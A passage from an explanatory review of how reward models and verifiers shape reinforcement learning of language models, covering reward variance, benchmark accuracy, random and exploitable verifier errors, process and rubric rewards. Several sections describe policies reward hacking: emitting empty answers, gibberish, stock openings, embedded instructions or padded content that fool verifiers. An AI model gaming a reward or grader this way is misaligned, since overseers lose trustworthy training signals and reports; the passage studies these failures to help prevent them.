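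The two starting models both come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, but that difference was enough to remove nearly all the benefit of PPO. The drop was smaller for the two reward models fitted to different prompts, and their best-of-16 results were also mediocre given their benchmark scores. The mismatch in prompts seems to hurt both best-of-16 selection and PPO training.

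Malik and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can guide the choice of a ready-made reward model for best-of-n. For PPO, they conclude that developers should "take the recipe" instead of the checkpoint (the file of trained weights), using the top-scoring model's data and settings to fit a new reward model that starts from a model in the same family as their policy. Fitting a new model gives up much of the saving that makes reuse attractive.

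The evidence for this advice comes from one policy and only three reward models built on a different base. The team couldn't test more distant families because the reward models and the policy had to split text into tokens in the same way. They also didn't establish why the mismatch matters. In a separate test, reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did, but the team didn't show that this caused the poor PPO results.

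### Why small gaps make training slow

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a more general explanation. It rests on the reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the answers that a policy is likely to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

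Here r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt, and y and y′ are two independent answers. Adding the same constant to every answer's score on a prompt doesn't change the variance, but multiplying all scores by λ multiplies the variance by λ². Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, so a model with any given accuracy can have arbitrarily small variance.

The variance matters because policy-gradient training weights each answer by its distance from the average score:

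$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, every term is close to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this gradient is at most the square root of the reward variance times a factor that depends only on the policy. Low reward variance therefore leads to small gradient steps, regardless of how the reward model ranks the answers.

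A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives of the training objective are also small when the variance is low. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is

$$t=\Omega\big(V^{-1/3}\big),$$

meaning at least a constant times V^(−1/3). If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound holds for progress on the reward model's own score and on true quality alike. It is only a lower bound, so it doesn't guarantee that high variance makes training fast.

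Suppose a policy gives three answers with equal probability, and their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0. One reward model ranks them perfectly, with scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, which puts the two worst answers in the wrong order. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per answer, the push towards an answer is its probability times its score's distance from the mean score. For the best answer, this is about 0.0003 with the perfect ranking and 0.21 with the flawed one, over 600 times as much. In best-of-n, however, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfect ranking is always at least as good as a flawed one.

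They also prove an extreme version of the example for these simple policies. For any starting policy, training is arbitrarily slow with some perfectly accurate reward model and fast with some model that misranks almost every pair of answers. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above all the others, so its errors among the rest hardly matter. Training time then depends on how often the starting policy gives that answer.

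For the same reason, the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, A and B. One reward model gives A a high score and every other answer the same low score, while a second does the same for B. If a policy sometimes produces A but almost never B, only the first reward model gives it a usable signal. The second is the better choice for a policy that sometimes produces B but almost never A. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score can't capture this dependence on the policy.

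### Testing the effect of variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a known true reward, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They fitted five new reward models to its preferences, varying the share of training prompts with answers from the policy itself from 100% to 0%. Answers to the other prompts came from other models in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made one more reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which keeps every ranking correct but almost removes the gaps between scores on those prompts.

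| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

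They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that uses the average score of the other answers to the same prompt as its baseline. The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers correlated at −0.51 with the gain in true reward. An average of variance and accuracy predicted that gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

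For the first couple of epochs, the policy's true reward rose faster when the team trained it on an imperfect reward model (a proxy) than when they trained it on the true reward, which had a lower variance. But with more training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit the proxy's errors. Training on accurate reward models produced more true reward for a given KL divergence from the starting policy, an advantage that a comparison by training time doesn't show.

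These correlations come from only six reward models, and the team built one of them to have perfect accuracy and low variance. That model is largely why the correlation between accuracy and progress is negative. The correlation between variance and true reward was also weaker in the other versions of the experiment: 0.41 with a smaller policy, 0.39 with a different model as the true reward, and 0.26 when the policy had first learned from the same data as the reward models. The correlation between variance and training score stayed between 0.66 and 0.94. Variance therefore predicts how fast a policy will raise its training score much more reliably than it predicts whether the policy's answers will improve.

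Results with four public reward models support the same conclusion. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it almost always produced the largest gain in the reward model's own score. But it was the least accurate on the policies' answers. Training one Llama policy with a billion parameters on RM-Gemma-2B raised that reward model's score by 0.90 and the true reward by 0.27. Training the same policy on RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised the true reward by 0.32, although that reward model scored only 74.5 on the original RewardBench. With GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 90.9, the true reward rose by 0.28.

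The best reward model changed with the policy. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best of the four for another billion-parameter Llama policy, already instruction-tuned, and GRM-Gemma-2-2B was narrowly the best for a Pythia policy. But GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best for all three policies of about 3 billion parameters, though in one case its lead was smaller than the margin of error. These experiments support the claim that a single ranking of reward models can mislead, but they don't show how often it does.

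### Can normalising the scores restore the variance?

Multiplying the scores would widen gaps that are too small, but it may not improve training. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends. They point out that training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, so when the true gradient is tiny, the estimate may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise too. Malik and colleagues tried something similar when they repeated their mismatched PPO runs with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05. For the optimal policy, this is the same as multiplying the scores by about 1.5, and the mismatched models still did worse.

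How developers normalise rewards matters more than whether they do. In their main experiments, Razin and colleagues had already divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers, 10 to each of 500 prompts. This fixes each model's total variance at 1, so the variances in the table are roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For the true reward, that share was about a quarter, and the rest came from differences between prompts.

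Normalising across prompts therefore makes training sensitive to prompt shifts, which otherwise leave the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose two prompts each have answers scoring 1, 0 and −1. Dividing by the overall standard deviation turns each gap of 1 into 1.22. If the reward model adds 10 to every score for one prompt, the overall standard deviation rises from 0.82 to 5.07, and the same gaps shrink to 0.20. The training signal is now about six times weaker, although the raw gaps between answers to the same prompt haven't changed. With a fixed β, the KL penalty therefore counts for about six times as much relative to the reward.

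One alternative is to divide rewards by their typical spread within prompts. Razin and colleagues tried this with a one-billion-parameter Pythia policy. The correlation between their original variance measure and the gain in true reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28, while the correlation between accuracy on the policy's own answers and that gain rose from 0.29 to 0.42. With six reward models, neither change means much by itself, but both are in the direction we would expect if better normalisation made variance matter less and accuracy matter more.

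GRPO's usual division by each group's standard deviation goes further and would almost exactly undo the shrinking that produced the slow but perfectly accurate model. Suppose there are two answers per prompt, the number Razin and colleagues sampled. In RLOO, each answer's baseline is the other answer's score, so the update is proportional to the gap between the two scores. In the usual form of GRPO, any two different scores become +1 and −1, so the reward model influences training only through which answer it scores higher.

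Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO with the four public reward models. For the Pythia policy, GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave the largest gain in true reward, 0.131, despite having the lowest variance. The model with the highest variance gave a gain of 0.080. For the billion-parameter Llama policy without instruction tuning, the four gains ranged from 0.274 to 0.290, and the differences were within the margin of error. These results give no sign that higher variance led to better answers under GRPO, although training with RM-Gemma-2B again produced the largest increase in the reward model's own score.

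Dividing by each group's spread can also amplify noise. If two answers are equally good and their scores differ by 0.001 because of noise, GRPO treats this like a real gap of 3 points. A reward model that can barely separate a policy's answers will often also rank them in the wrong order, which normalisation cannot correct. The theory is therefore most useful as a warning about methods that keep the size of the gaps, such as RLOO and GRPO without the division.

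### How well does accuracy predict the result?

The most systematic comparison of the two jobs is by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They fitted ten reward models to the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the available improvement a proxy delivered:

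$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}})-J(\pi_0)}.$$

J is a policy's average true reward, and π₀ is the starting policy. The other two policies result from optimising the proxy and the true reward with the same settings. If optimising the true reward raises J by 2 points and optimising the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. The shortfall is called regret.

A proxy's accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy still produced quite different amounts of regret. In best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted results on mathematics, with a rank correlation of 0.61. In PPO the rank correlation was 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others.

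Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would tell us if a proxy's errors were as simple as possible. They assume that the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Their equations then simplify to

$$d=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big),$$

where a is pairwise accuracy and d is the share of any gain in the proxy's score that is real on average. At 75% accuracy half of the gain is real, and at 90% about nine-tenths. Under these assumptions, accuracy alone would be enough to predict the outcome. The measured best-of-n results included clear outliers, which suggests that the errors of real reward models are not just independent noise. If errors are concentrated in particular kinds of answer, selection can seek those answers out.

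How well a reward model's accuracy predicts results also depends on the pairs used to measure it. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer best predicted best-of-n results, while accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling answer best predicted PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model must correctly judge better answers than the starting policy usually gives. They also found that expected calibration error had almost no correlation with the results of either method (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO).

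These results come from a simplified setting in which the "true" reward was always another model of the same type, random label flips caused the differences between models, and PPO ran without a KL penalty. Real reward models also share biases, such as a bias towards long answers, which label flips don't reproduce.

Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, used human judgement instead. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of nine reward models selected preferred and rejected answers, and the team trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each set of selections with DPO. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and collected 12,190 votes.

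The final ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. On the site's Elo scale, this gap means people would prefer the best model to the worst about 56% of the time. The original Llama model, from which training started, had a rating of 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced a policy that people liked no better.

Pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings better than any other measure the team tried. The correlation reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. The ability to rank whole language models had almost no correlation with the ratings, so a reward model that is good for evaluating systems can still be poor for training them. On hard prompts, for example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B put 20 language models in nearly the same order as human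 voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it agreed with people on only 56.6% of individual pairs, and the policy trained on its choices had a rating of 1173.

This result is consistent with variance being important. The reward models in this experiment only chose answers, and DPO never used their scores, so the size of the gaps between scores couldn't affect the result. The training depended on the order of the answers, as best-of-n does, so it makes sense that accuracy was the best predictor. The experiment provides little evidence about whether accuracy would predict results equally well with PPO.

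### Can a better benchmark predict both jobs?

The test pairs could also explain a weak link between accuracy and results. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, examined this possibility in mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong. They used 14 public reward models, including several process reward models, whose step scores they combined with the geometric mean.

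For each reward model, they increased n in best-of-n to as many as 1,024 answers and followed both the model's own score and a trusted measure of quality. Their measure of overoptimisation is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the trusted one:

$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(u)-g(u)|\,du}{\int_0^k f(u)\,du}.$$

Here f is the trusted measure, g is the reward model's score, and u measures how hard best-of-n has selected, up to a maximum k. A γ of 0 means f and g rise together. Although γ comes from best-of-n, it also accounted for more than 70% of the variation in PPO results between reward models. But measuring γ for one reward model takes over 500,000 model runs, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would predict it with less compute.

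The researchers compared 16 ways of building the test. The mathematics part of the original RewardBench pairs solutions written by people with wrong answers from an early version of GPT-4. For one of the two policies, accuracy on these pairs explained only 3% of the variation in γ. Part of the problem was length. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and step-by-step solutions from a language model averaged 407, so a reward model could tell many of the pairs apart by their style. The best test, which explained 94% of the variation, used three right and three wrong answers to each problem from a range of language models, and counted the reward model as correct on a problem only if it scored every right answer above every wrong one.

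This strict count predicted best-of-n results well, but a simple average over all the pairs predicted PPO results better. The best designs accounted for over 83% of the variation in PPO results. A design that matched γ more closely, at about 90%, accounted for only 74%. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should use γ to check a benchmark, not as a target. But with 14 reward models, the difference between 74% and 83% could easily be chance.

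*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim for individual tastes. It has two good answers to each of 2,830 questions, one written to meet a particular user's stated needs and one written to ignore them. Human raters gave both high marks for factual accuracy and relevance, but gave them average scores of about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 on the user's own criteria. The best scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the intended answer in at most 75.9% of cases in any subject area. It had to guess what the user wanted from the question alone, without seeing the user's profile.

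Ma and colleagues report that scores on this benchmark correlate better with both best-of-n and PPO results than scores on earlier personal-preference benchmarks do. This is good evidence that a test should resemble the task, but weaker evidence that this benchmark is better in general. The team used the same kind of personal criteria to build the pairs and to grade the policies' answers, which gives their benchmark a built-in advantage over any that uses different criteria.

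### What accuracy is still good for

A reward model's accuracy still matters. In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, a reward model that scored 6.1 on the benchmark lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0, and one that scored 22.1 left it almost unchanged at 54.2. An accuracy test takes little compute and would have ruled out both reward models. It would have been much less useful for choosing among the nine matched models that scored about 50 or more, and it would have favoured the three Llama-based models that hardly helped.

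There is also less evidence about training than about best-of-n. Malik and colleagues could test 113 reward models in best-of-n because the policy had to generate its answers only once. Every PPO result needs a new training run, and they had 17. They reported the best checkpoint from runs with various settings, which shows what a reward model can achieve with careful tuning and a way to tell when to stop. Wen and colleagues removed the KL penalty, and Razin and colleagues trained for only a few epochs on policies of about 3 billion parameters or fewer. A different penalty or a longer run could change which reward model performs best, particularly since high variance helps most early in training and accuracy matters more later.

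Developers can check a reward model against their own policy before a full training run. Razin and colleagues estimated both variance and accuracy from 10 answers to each of 500 prompts. Estimating variance requires only the 5,000 scores, while estimating accuracy takes more work because it also requires trustworthy judgements of the same answers. Both estimates apply to the starting policy, and training then moves it towards answers that neither estimate covered.

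## What happens when a policy learns the scorer's mistakes?

Suppose a policy solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts and gives an empty answer in another 1%, and the verifier wrongly accepts the empty answers. If the verifier judges everything else correctly, its accuracy is 99%, but half of the answers it rewards are empty. Training makes both kinds of answer more likely, and the empty answer is easier to learn because it is the same for every problem. If empty answers came to make up most of the policy's output, the unchanged verifier would be wrong most of the time.

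A test on a fixed set of answers weights each kind of error by how often it occurred when the set was collected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and finds that almost all the published error rates come from fixed sets. One verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger models. That comparison didn't involve training, and Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has directly measured how far fixed tests understate the number of exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

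### Random errors and the factor J

A verifier that rewards answers with 1 or 0 can make two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers it rejects. Errors are random if they depend only on whether the answer is correct. In that case wrong answers earn ρ⁺ on average and correct answers earn 1 − ρ⁻. If r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward r̃ is

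$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

The first term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes it. J is the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers, which would be 1 with a perfect verifier.

Gupta and Joshi report a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. If its errors were random, the average push towards correct answers would be about half as strong as with a perfect verifier, before the further factor that GRPO adds by dividing by the group's standard deviation. On the same problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a J of 0.896.

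*Rate or Fate?* (Rad et al., 2026) predicts that a policy learns more slowly when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. The paper's code-generation experiments matched the predicted direction. But at the same J of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward.

Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing. J alone doesn't predict whether training will succeed, even when errors are random. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, where J is 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final result if training stops after a fixed number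 of epochs or uses a KL penalty.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Other errors depend on a property of the answer, such as a phrase or a format. The policy can learn to exploit such an error if it produces that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

You can't predict from J what such an error will do. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, makes no other mistakes, and the phrase appears in one in 1,000 wrong answers. Its J is 0.999, almost perfect. But wrong answers with the phrase earn 1 and other wrong answers earn 0, and subtracting the group's mean does not remove that difference. If training spreads the phrase to 90% of wrong answers, the false-positive rate rises to 0.9 and J falls to 0.1. The original J was correct for the starting policy, but training changed the mix of answers it was averaged over.

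Egashira and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by adding errors to a reliable checker for arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that with a clean checker, the policy solved 85.6% of problems on the first attempt. When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular keyword, the rate fell to 0.6%. When the trigger for acceptance was a stock opening phrase instead, the rate levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the starting policy produced the trigger and how much more reward the trigger earned than an average answer. A trigger that worked only half the time had little effect because it offered too little extra reward.

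Policies also find triggers that nobody planted. In one run with a language-model judge, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the same short opening phrase. With another judge, training on mathematics collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed, mostly because the policy began giving empty answers. A developer who tried only one seed could easily have missed the problem.

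Some scoring errors depend on the answer but do little harm. When incomplete software tests accepted wrong programs, the training reward rose by 8.37 points more than it should have, while accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. The error rate did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

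In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied a verifier first in static tests and then in training. Rule-based checkers for mathematics are almost always right when they accept an answer, but they reject many correct answers written in an unexpected form. The team therefore used a small language model to recheck the rejected answers.

On answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised the second verifier's recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73. Both measures are low because easy cases never reached this verifier.

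The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and had GPT-4o grade its answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint as an independent "oracle". GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with those of human annotators. After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply and diverged from the oracle reward, which later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of meaningless text.

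At its best checkpoint, the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 55.6 on six benchmarks. The rule-based checker alone gave 55.0, and adding the verifier without fine-tuning gave 57.3. The 55.6 leaves out most of the damage, because the policy got worse after that checkpoint.

Huang and colleagues looked for weaknesses directly by building 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. The table shows how often several verifiers accepted six of these kinds.

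| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Misleading opening | Explanation in place of an answer | Web markup | Embedded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | 25.5% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% | 16.1% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | 28.5% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
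| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 30.2% | 61.6% | 18.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning made the verifier more vulnerable to five of the six types of trick. It made the verifier less vulnerable to gibberish, but that was still one of the two tricks the policy learned, so a policy can still exploit a weakness that fine-tuning has reduced.

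General-Verifier and xVerify-3B both had a precision of 0.90 in the static test, and General-Verifier had the higher recall. These scores did not predict that General-Verifier would accept over a quarter of some kinds of deceptive answers and xVerify-3B almost none. General-Verifier is generative, so it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and a deceptive answer can steer that reasoning. xVerify-3B is discriminative and gives only the verdict. When the team trained a policy with xVerify-3B, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward, with no late collapse.

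Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers for this reason, but the only two they tested come from the xVerify project, so either the project's training data or the discriminative format could explain the result. Audits of the same model can also give different results. Qwen2.5-72B looks safe in the table, but Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which single symbols and generic openings raised its average false-positive rate to 66.8%. A low false-positive rate applies only to the deceptive answers and judging prompt that the auditor used.

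### Process reward models as training rewards

A process reward model grades every step, so it gives a policy more scores to exploit. To rank whole solutions, developers commonly take the minimum or the product of the step scores. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the step rewards instead, so the total depends on the number of steps.

Suppose a solution has S steps with scores r₁ to r_S, and we add a constant b to each score. The sum changes from R to

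$$R'=\sum_{j=1}^{S}(r_j+b)=R+bS.$$

The gap between two solutions A and B therefore changes by b(S_A − S_B). For example, if A has three steps that score 0.9 each and B has six that score 0.5 each, the totals are 2.7 and 3.0, and the longer solution wins. If we subtract 0.5 from every step score (b = −0.5), the totals become 1.2 and 0, and the shorter one wins. The ranking switches at b = −0.1, where both totals are 2.4.

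GRPO's baseline doesn't remove the length bias that arises when every step score is off by a constant b and the scores are summed. It subtracts the group's mean, which includes b times the average number of steps, so a solution still gains or loses b for each step above that average. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum removes this bias, because the error shifts every solution's minimum by b, regardless of length. Multiplying scores between 0 and 1 introduces a different bias, towards short solutions. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, while 20 give 0.36.

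Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used a process reward model first to rank answers and then to train a policy. Choosing the model's top-ranked answer out of 1,024 raised accuracy on competition mathematics to 62.6%, from 42.4% for a single answer. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the model's step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training.

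The policy had learned to write steps that discussed the problem without solving it. These preliminary steps scored well, while attempts at a solution risked errors and low scores. Summing the step scores rewarded the policy for each preliminary step, even if the solution later failed. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. The worst step now determines the reward for itself and every step before it, and later steps get nothing. If the first mistake is the worst step, the preliminary steps share its low score.

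Training with the minimum matched the accuracy of training on checked final answers in about 30% of the steps. The five benchmark scores average 48.3 for both methods, although the paper reports 49.3 for the process reward model. But around step 270, the policy began to output irrelevant pleasantries or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these openings high scores because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the lack of a solution afterward didn't lower them.

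Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5, so the improvement in stability is clearer than the improvement in ability.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports an even larger failure on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.11% when its training reward was a rule-based check of the final answer, and 31.16% when the reward was the product of step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Gupta and Joshi list this as a fall from the first score to the second, but the scores come from separate training runs.

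For a policy with 7 billion parameters, the difference almost disappeared (92.33% versus 92.00%). The larger policy may be more robust, but its training also differed. Its answers could be four times as long, and the team updated only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

The smaller policy didn't always do badly with the process reward model either. When the team trained it only on hard problems that it had never solved in sampling, it scored 36.4% on MATH-500 with the process reward model and 20.0% with the final-answer check. When trained on all the problems, it had scored 14.2% with the process reward model and 39.8% with the check. On the hard problems, the check usually rejects every answer in a group and provides no signal, so even an unreliable step score can be useful.

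Agrawal and colleagues therefore tried using the process reward model only when the check rejected every answer to a problem. This raised the failed setup's GSM8K score from 31.16% to 71.00%, so the failure seems to depend on letting the process reward model override a reliable check.

On the hard problems, solutions from the policy trained on Qwen's scores averaged 0.508 on Qwen's model but only 0.033 on Math-Shepherd, a second process reward model. Solutions from a policy trained with VeriGate, the team's own method, averaged 0.201 on Qwen's model and 0.142 on Math-Shepherd. The higher Math-Shepherd score shows that the VeriGate policy exploited Qwen's model less, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was more useful, because both policies got fewer than 2% of the answers right.

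#### Process rewards without step labels

A process reward model's labels may also affect how easily a policy can exploit it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) fitted one without human labels or known final answers. They marked the steps in a solution as correct up to a possible first error, then measured the probability a language model assigned to those marks. The process reward model learned to choose the error positions that the language model rated most probable when it scored several solutions together.

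This unsupervised model was competitive with models fitted to human step labels at choosing the best of eight answers. It also worked better as a training reward than a supervised model fitted to the same solutions. Policies quickly learned to exploit the supervised model, but they exploited the unsupervised one less often and less severely. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training with the unsupervised model also gave 4% higher accuracy than rewarding correct final answers. Models with similar ranking ability therefore behaved differently in training, and in this case human labels gave no extra protection against exploitation.

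Other researchers have trained policies with process rewards while keeping some link to the outcome. *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) centres the step rewards according to whether the final answer is right, then uses them in GRPO, and reports gains on four mathematics benchmarks. *Step-GRPO* adds step scores to a reward for the whole solution and reports more accurate and shorter reasoning than its reinforcement learning baselines. *Spark* (2025) attempts the harder case without reference answers. It generates synthetic judgements by comparing and critiquing repeated checks of a solution, fits process reward models to these judgements, and uses those models as the reward in GRPO.

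### When the scorer marks a list of criteria

Medical advice and scientific explanations have no single final answer to check, so developers often write a rubric that lists criteria for a good response to one prompt and gives each a weight. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted total is the reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier agreed with the majority verdict of three frontier models from different companies. On medical criteria, the weak verifier agreed 82.9% of the time and the strong one 92.1%.

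They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each verifier. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. With the weak verifier, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend.

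The first of these figures is far above the weak verifier's error rate before training, when 10.3% of its medical judgements were wrong credits. Part of the difference arises because the team counted new credits, which include cases where an inconsistent verifier changed its verdict between checkpoints. Errors are therefore more common among new credits than among all judgements. This could explain a high starting level but not the steady rise with the weak verifier.

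HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same difference. With the weak verifier, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the one required. Each type accounted for about a third of the cases, and the proportions hardly changed during training.

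A better verifier also couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. After the policy was trained on medical prompts with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

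In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something. The policy could therefore score higher by adding facts and disclaimers, and it lost little for errors or padding. This explanation is based on correlations, and the team ran each setup only once. The panel models could also make some of the same mistakes as the verifiers.

### Measuring exploitation against an exact answer

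In most of these experiments, another imperfect judge determines the "true" quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a task where a program can calculate the right explanation. Access rules allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features were responsible for each decision.

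The policy had to explain a decision by naming those features. Its true reward was high if it named all the relevant features and no others. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each of several flawed verifiers and calculated the true reward during training. The starting policy had a true reward of 0.731, and training on the exact reward raised it to 0.871 on average over two runs.

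One flawed verifier checked only whether the features the policy named were sufficient to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so the policy learned to name extra ones. In one answer late in training, it named eight features when only three mattered. The verifier's reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667.

Other flaws had different effects:

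- A verifier that checked only whether the decision was right soon gave every answer full marks. In 137 of 150 steps there was no difference between rewards to learn from, and the true reward ended at 0.714.
- Random errors in reading which features an answer named did little harm at a rate of 5% per feature, with a final true reward of 0.821. At 15% and 30%, it ended at 0.678 and 0.641 in the first runs.
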